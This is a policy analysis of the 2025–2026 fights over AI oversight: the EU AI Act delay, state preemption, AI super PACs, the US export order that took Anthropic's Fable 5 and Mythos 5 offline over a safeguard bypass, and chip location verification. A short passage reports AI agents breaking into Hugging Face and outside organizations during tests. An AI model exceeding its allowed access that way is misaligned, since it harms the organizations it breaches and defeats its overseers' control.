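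In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. The US government was also pressing its allies to regulate less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

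Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay. They argued that it would leave people unprotected from systems already in use, and that companies which had prepared on time would lose out to those that had waited. More than a hundred such groups signed a letter against the wider package.

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which were already in force. It also added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on using AI to make sexual images of children, or intimate images of people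 without their consent.

European industry got most of what it asked for, but the delay is weak evidence of a backlash because the standards were late, and the EU might have had to postpone the duties even if nobody had complained. The staged timetable probably helped the companies, much as a similar one helped opponents of Washington State's ergonomics rule, because they could attack the high-risk duties for two years before anyone had to obey them. If the Commission sticks to the new dates, the Act will lose 12 to 16 months of enforcement but no powers permanently.

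### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In the United States, some of the angriest opposition was to the removal of oversight. State laws on AI had grown from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). AI companies complained of rules that differed from state to state, and many wanted preemption, in which a national rule overrides state laws. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri writes that its supporters warned the country would otherwise lose the race against China. The bill offered no national safety rules to replace the state ones.

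This time the states stood to lose something, and they were well placed to organize. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban, and so did seventeen Republican governors. Their allies included children's safety groups and musicians, who had won state laws against AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to negotiate a shorter ban with exceptions, then gave up and moved to strike the provision from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

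The New Republic attributes the margin to the popularity of state AI laws. Their popularity explains why the ban was in trouble, but the 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition to it, because senators had no reason to go on record for the ban once negotiations had collapsed and it was going to fail. Even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it. House leaders soon tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed.

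President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold some federal money from states whose laws they found too burdensome. A draft had singled out SB 53. Wiener correctly told The New Republic that a president can't nullify a state law by executive order, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funds could still discourage states from passing AI laws.

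Several states went ahead anyway. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act a week after Trump's order. Before signing, she negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The 2026 laws mostly concerned who should check the developers' work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists these:

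- Connecticut passed a law in May that lets the state choose up to five expert organizations to assess AI systems in a pilot program.
- Illinois enacted a law in July that requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of their assessments of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028.
- California passed two bills in September. One lets organizations that evaluate AI earn an official designation from the state, and the other makes AI auditors register by 2029. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

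Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped, with a start date two years later than the one in SB 1047. A developer that does business in both states will face most of the monitoring that SB 1047 would have required, but not its rules on shutdown and release.

Trump's attempt to reduce oversight therefore did not stop it from growing, but it is less clear whether the attempt made it grow faster. State legislatures were passing more AI laws every year before anyone in Congress proposed banning such laws, and the incidents of 2026 gave them new reasons to act. The threat of a ban could also have led some legislators to act sooner, while they still could, but there is no good evidence of how many did.

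### Money in the 2026 elections

The same dispute reached the congressional elections. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
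| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of the races were still undecided. Other counts are lower. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found $79 million across 68 seats. Some of the gap may come from spending that the networks count but that doesn't appear in election filings.

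Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending helped another advocate of regulation win the nomination.

According to NDTV Profit, the victory also mobilized advocates of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

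*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed the election filings and found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The results in the table are therefore nearly useless as a measure of the networks' influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. The most it spent on a competitive race was more than $4 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but it was a good year for Democrats, so AI may have had little to do with their losses.

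A few individual results may matter more than the totals. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Olson's theory implies that all the organized money would be on the companies' side. Advocates of regulation matched that money because Anthropic, a large AI developer, and some of its founders funded them. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Opponents can therefore say that the campaign for safeguards serves one company's commercial interests. They also need less support, because a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a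 veto, and a few well-placed allies can be enough to stop or weaken it.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations. Further disclosures included cases of agents probing US government websites. These incidents were real, unlike the hypothetical risks Lofgren had complained about in 2024, but none came close to the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that SB 1047 was written to prevent.

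On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down and accept outside evaluators. Musk endorsed it, as did Altman, whose company, OpenAI, had lobbied against both of Wiener's bills. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* quotes Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, saying he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation and oversight.

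The change has several possible explanations. The companies' leaders may have been frightened by what their own systems had done. They may also have wanted one national law to replace a growing number of state ones. Some critics thought they wanted to please investors before selling shares to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. A company also risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. A better test would be whether the companies support a particular bill that would burden them, as Anthropic did with SB 53.

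Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. When he returned to office in 2025, he had repealed Joe Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers to share test results with the government. His administration had mostly treated oversight as an obstacle in the race with China, apart from an export order in June that took two Anthropic models offline.

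Some Republicans in Congress disagreed. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed that developers be able to shut down their systems, the requirement that critics of SB 1047 had called technically infeasible two years earlier. But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to Trump, and the House recessed until after the elections.

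The White House offered a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a 308-word accord. It said developers should follow safety protocols, set up internal teams to monitor their own work and have outside auditors assess it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His administration did not explain how it would check whether they were following the accord.

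David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was no substitute for law. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said it lacked even the specific guidelines on testing and reporting in the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden. The accord gives critics a public promise to quote if a signatory breaks it, but that is weak oversight. The FTC offers more forceful oversight, and it confirmed that autumn that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers.

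Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. The proposals they have drafted or will inherit, some of them bipartisan, include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, mandatory incident reports and a required "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban AI that exceeds human intelligence. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas a final law should include.

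Such a law will usually need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. One analyst quoted by the Associated Press suggested that Democrats build on the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covered child safety, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and public education about AI. A bill on those subjects might pass, but it wouldn't do much about agents that break into other companies' computers.

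Nat Purser, whose organization campaigns for mandatory audits, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the states' new laws put pressure on Congress. Those state laws are also what many companies most want a federal law to override, and members of Congress haven't agreed on preemption. A federal law that required incident reports but overrode Illinois's audit requirement could leave developers with less oversight than if Congress did nothing.

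## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export rules to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. This was the first federal limit on the release of an advanced AI model. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night. The department withdrew the order on June 30, after protests from security experts, members of Congress and foreign politicians. The backlash appears to have defeated the oversight measure, but the government also got a lot in return for withdrawing it.

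### Before the order

The Trump administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept its models out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

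*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second quarrel. In April, Anthropic gave a few companies an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they could repair their own systems. The government later approved a list of 111 more organizations. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The firm named in some press accounts denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off access as soon as officials asked.

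On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on the voluntary review of new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

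Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that the draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The industry therefore got most of the reduction it asked for before the review existed.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations that defend software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on an unrelated call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury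 Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

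The order didn't mention American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality. A US billing address doesn't show whether a customer is a citizen. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but the first few days of talks produced no agreement. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

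### The government's reasons

Officials thought Mythos could do more damage than any other model on the market, so a way around Fable's safeguards might give anyone a dangerous tool. David Sacks, an adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and, according to S&P Global (2026), said it "wasn't based on a phone call".

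Acting fast made sense if the officials were right about the danger, because withdrawing a model after a serious attack would be too late. But Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings that anyone outside the government could check.

Some officials also cited Anthropic's attitude, which was a weaker reason. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they complain that the company failed to "honor" the June 2 order, but that order was voluntary and agencies hadn't yet designed the review it called for. Anthropic also claimed that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the decision, but the officials' complaints made it easier for critics to suspect a grudge.

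### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Exporters normally check a published list to see whether they need a license. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

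In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used either one to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

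The controls also depended on treating use of a model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in Texas who hands secret designs to a French colleague has exported them to France. But a person who types a question into Fable gets only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

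Past practice supports that view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. This suggests its members thought the law didn't yet cover it, although legislatures sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The government could reply that users can copy a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay counters that the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with effort, work out much of its source code.

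*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives a better argument for the government. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answers might therefore count as technology even if access to the model doesn't. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal dispute thus depends partly on how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

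Critics also thought the letter contradicted the June 2 order, which they read as ruling out mandatory licensing. The order says only that nothing in its section on new models authorizes a licensing requirement, and it leaves agencies' other legal powers alone. Lutnick relied on one of those powers, so he didn't breach the order. Ten days earlier, though, companies could reasonably have expected that the government would not do this.

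### Who objected

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, that rival models could find the same flaws, and that recalling a model for such a reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to lose, since investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

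Cybersecurity professionals quickly opposed the order. On June 14 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, released an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signers argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere, including from Chinese models.

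The signers' two claims are in some tension, because if other models were just as useful, defenders lost little when Fable went offline. Both can be true only if Fable was better than its rivals at defensive work other than what the bypass exposed. The signers had a stronger case about Mythos 5, which had gone only to vetted organizations and had no close substitute.

Customers and foreign politicians had other grievances. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. These lawmakers objected to depending on the United States, and lifting the order couldn't satisfy them because the US government could issue another.

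Some of the critics wanted stricter regulation of AI. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein called on Congress to set standards and a procedure for such decisions. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what standard he had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. One of the four, Ted Lieu, co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act" a month later, so he didn't object to the power itself.

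### Why the government reversed the order

Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* points out that this explanation was analysis and that no official gave it as the reason. Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation and a new assessment of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

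The timing supports Lutnick's explanation to some extent. On the first weekend, when the open letter was only starting to gather signatures, Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", so the government seems to have wanted a settlement before the opposition grew. The two sides were reportedly working on a deal five days before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have started the talks, though it gave the government a reason to finish them before a judge examined its legal theory.

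Anthropic also made real concessions. It trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. It promised to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on rules for releasing future models. It also offered officials earlier access to powerful models, and staff and computing power to test them. The government would probably have got less if it had simply been retreating from criticism.

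Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it returned first, to approved organizations, while the public waited for Fable. If officials had mainly wanted to placate angry customers, they would have restored Fable first. But the June 26 decision to restore Mythos addressed one of the security experts' main complaints, that defenders had lost their best tool, so the criticism may have influenced which users got access back.

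The government also made concessions. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible, and later accepted weaker ones. They may have yielded to critics or learned from Anthropic's engineers that they were asking for too much. A long ban would also have hurt the administration's program to sell American AI abroad.

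Negotiation is the better-supported explanation, and the backlash probably made it harder for the government to hold out. The third premise of the backlash argument is therefore only partly true here, because officials gave way for several reasons, including opposition, and got something in return.

### What oversight remained

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The effects also reached other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on June 26. Sam Altman said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", but after the wider release in July he called it "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

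The review was still officially voluntary, but developers had now seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June 2 order. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

Comparing May with July shows that the fourth premise is false. By July the restriction on Anthropic was gone, but the government had more access to new models than in May and a more believable threat behind its requests. The gain was smaller than Anthropic's list of promises suggests, because the company had already been letting government partners test its models for nearly two years. The government might have secured many of the same commitments without a shutdown by asking quietly under the voluntary review, though Anthropic would have had less reason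 to agree.

This kind of oversight also depends heavily on the officials in charge. Lutnick set no public threshold for sending similar letters to other developers. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to single companies. A developer on good terms with the White House could receive gentler treatment for the same flaw.

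A shared scale for judging how serious a bypass is would make decisions depend less on personal relations. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A source told Axios that the export controls might have been unnecessary if such a scale had existed in June. The government would still need experts to apply it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year to do the work Trump had already assigned to it.

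## Monitoring AI chips and AI laboratories

When officials and Anthropic quarreled over Fable 5 in June 2026, the government had no standing right to see a developer's safety tests. It had gained one on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of very large models report to the Commerce Department. Although the requirement didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model, it lasted less than fifteen months.

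It applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold that California later used in SB 1047. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of its safety tests. These included tests of whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Axios points out that Amazon found this kind of weakness in Fable. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

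Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting presidents make factories fill military orders first. It also lets the government demand information from industries that matter to defense, and the Commerce Department had used it for surveys for decades. Republicans and industry groups called the duty an overreach because Congress had never voted to use the act to supervise AI. Asking companies about a technology with military uses seems close to what the law already allowed. The critics had a better case against requiring the reports indefinitely, since surveys usually end.

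The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty probably had little to do with the repeal. The paperwork was trivial for a company spending $100 million on a model, and the largest developers never fought the duty as openly as they fought SB 1047. The platform attacked the whole order, which also covered discrimination, privacy and much else. The repeal looks more like a routine result of a change of government than a backlash against monitoring. But the duty had few defenders, because the reports were confidential and the public never saw any benefit from them.

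### Locating a chip by signal delay

US export rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers take them there. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. The *Financial Times* found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China this way in three months.

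Location verification means technical or documentary checks that show which country an AI chip is in. The technical method that Grunewald describes uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce, which proves its identity.
3. The landmark measures how long the answer took.

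Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's response arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because the chip takes time to respond and cables rarely run straight.

Suppose a customer says its chips are in Singapore, where the landmark is. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fiber. The customer can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a quick answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

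The method has gaps. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds could be up to about 1,500 km away. A landmark in Hanoi would need a much shorter time limit, because southern China is well within 1,000 km. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also put it in a decoy near the landmark, though that would be difficult. And a chip that never connects to the internet won't respond.

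Location verification would be cheap compared with the trade it is meant to stop. IAPS researchers estimate that the software update would cost less than $1 million, and that the system might need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The servers would measure roughly how far away a chip is, without revealing anything about the data on it.

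### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its House sponsors included Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of locating advanced chips sent abroad, but did not specify the method. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House also told the government to explore location verification. The same month, two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object to "burdensome" tracking and ask for a feasibility study first.

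The proposal caused trouble for Nvidia before anyone had voted on it. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips had no such features and never should. China's suspicion had some basis. Reuters reported two weeks later that US officials had secretly hidden trackers in some shipments of servers, though not in the chips.

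In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, again opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version that month. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares it with the original:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a basic way of locating chips | 180 days | One year |
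| Deadline for rules on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for studying stronger methods | One year | Two years |
| If the study finds a suitable stronger method | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it, within a further two years |

The 2026 version also lets the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random, because a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. She assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but she offers no evidence, and some people had argued that 180 days was unrealistic because major chip design changes take two or three years.

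The claim that tracking might be unworkable was weak by then. In December 2025 Nvidia had presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in. According to the news site Infobae, Foster later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical talks that of course they could comply. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia hasn't confirmed the story, and Foster wants his bill to pass, but his account fits what the software could already do. However, catching a smuggler who tampers with chips is harder than tracking the chips of a willing customer, and Nvidia never said whether Fleet Intelligence could catch one.

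### Nvidia's comparison with Clipper

In its statement, Nvidia compared controls built into chips with Clipper, the 1993 encryption chip that let the government unscramble telephone calls. Both add a feature that customers didn't ask for and that mainly serves the US government, which gives foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Buyers of AI chips could turn to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, although its chips are still far behind Nvidia's.

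Location verification for AI chips poses much smaller risks than the Clipper chip because it would not give the government a store of keys to private calls. A thief could have used Clipper's keys to listen in, but the landmark servers used to check a chip's location hold nothing comparable. A flaw in location verification would mostly help a smuggler pass off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Singapore. Some owners, such as a foreign army, might still want to keep even a rough location secret, and any new software can contain bugs.

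Most of Nvidia's statement concerned kill switches, which the Chip Security Act wouldn't require. The company compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also accepted software that locates or wipes a phone, as long as the user controls it. Its objection to features the user doesn't control does apply to the Act's location verification, which customers couldn't refuse.

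Nvidia's comparison with Clipper is stronger as a warning that stricter rules could follow. The FBI privately doubted that a voluntary Clipper would be enough, and Foster has said publicly that in 2027 he will propose a stricter law requiring every advanced chip to confirm that it has a license before it can connect. Whoever issued the licenses could keep a chip offline. An attacker who broke into the licensing system might do the same to a hospital's chips, which is the danger Nvidia described. Congress can still require location verification without licenses, but a company that expects verification to lead to licensing has a reason to fight both.

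The Clipper chip also had opponents with no commercial interest, such as cryptographers and civil libertarians. The most visible opponents of chip tracking were chip companies and the Chinese government, whose opposition did not help the case against it in Congress. Few people have ever owned a data center chip, and nobody uses one for private phone calls, which Clipper was designed to encrypt.

### The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive

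On October 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the data center company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two are not related. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips into China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12, and that Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump pressed its directors.

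China called the espionage claims unfounded, and Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he didn't believe Alice Huang was a spy and that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But he conceded that someone had smuggled computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

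Sponsors of three bills on chips used the news to press for adding the bills to the annual defense bill. Only the Chip Security Act is mainly about monitoring. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On the morning of the hearing, the committee's chairman, the Republican Tim Scott, became the last congressional leader to approve adding the bills, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

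The Chip Security Act was not yet law when Eastland wrote. Negotiators hadn't released the final text of the defense bill, and both houses still had to pass it. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, and the three measures had survived the talks in which the White House usually asks for final changes. Trump hadn't endorsed them, but in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wanted its military spending.

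A year earlier, at the same stage, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that stripped the Gain AI Act from the previous defense bill. The act would have required Nvidia to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. At the hearing, the act's sponsor, Republican Jim Banks, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to stop it.

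Other things had changed besides the scandal. The Senate's version of the defense bill already contained all three measures by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Democrats had just won both houses of the next Congress. Newly released records showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped as of May. The scandal probably mattered most because it made doing Nvidia a favor embarrassing in the last weeks of the talks, when the company would normally have asked for one.

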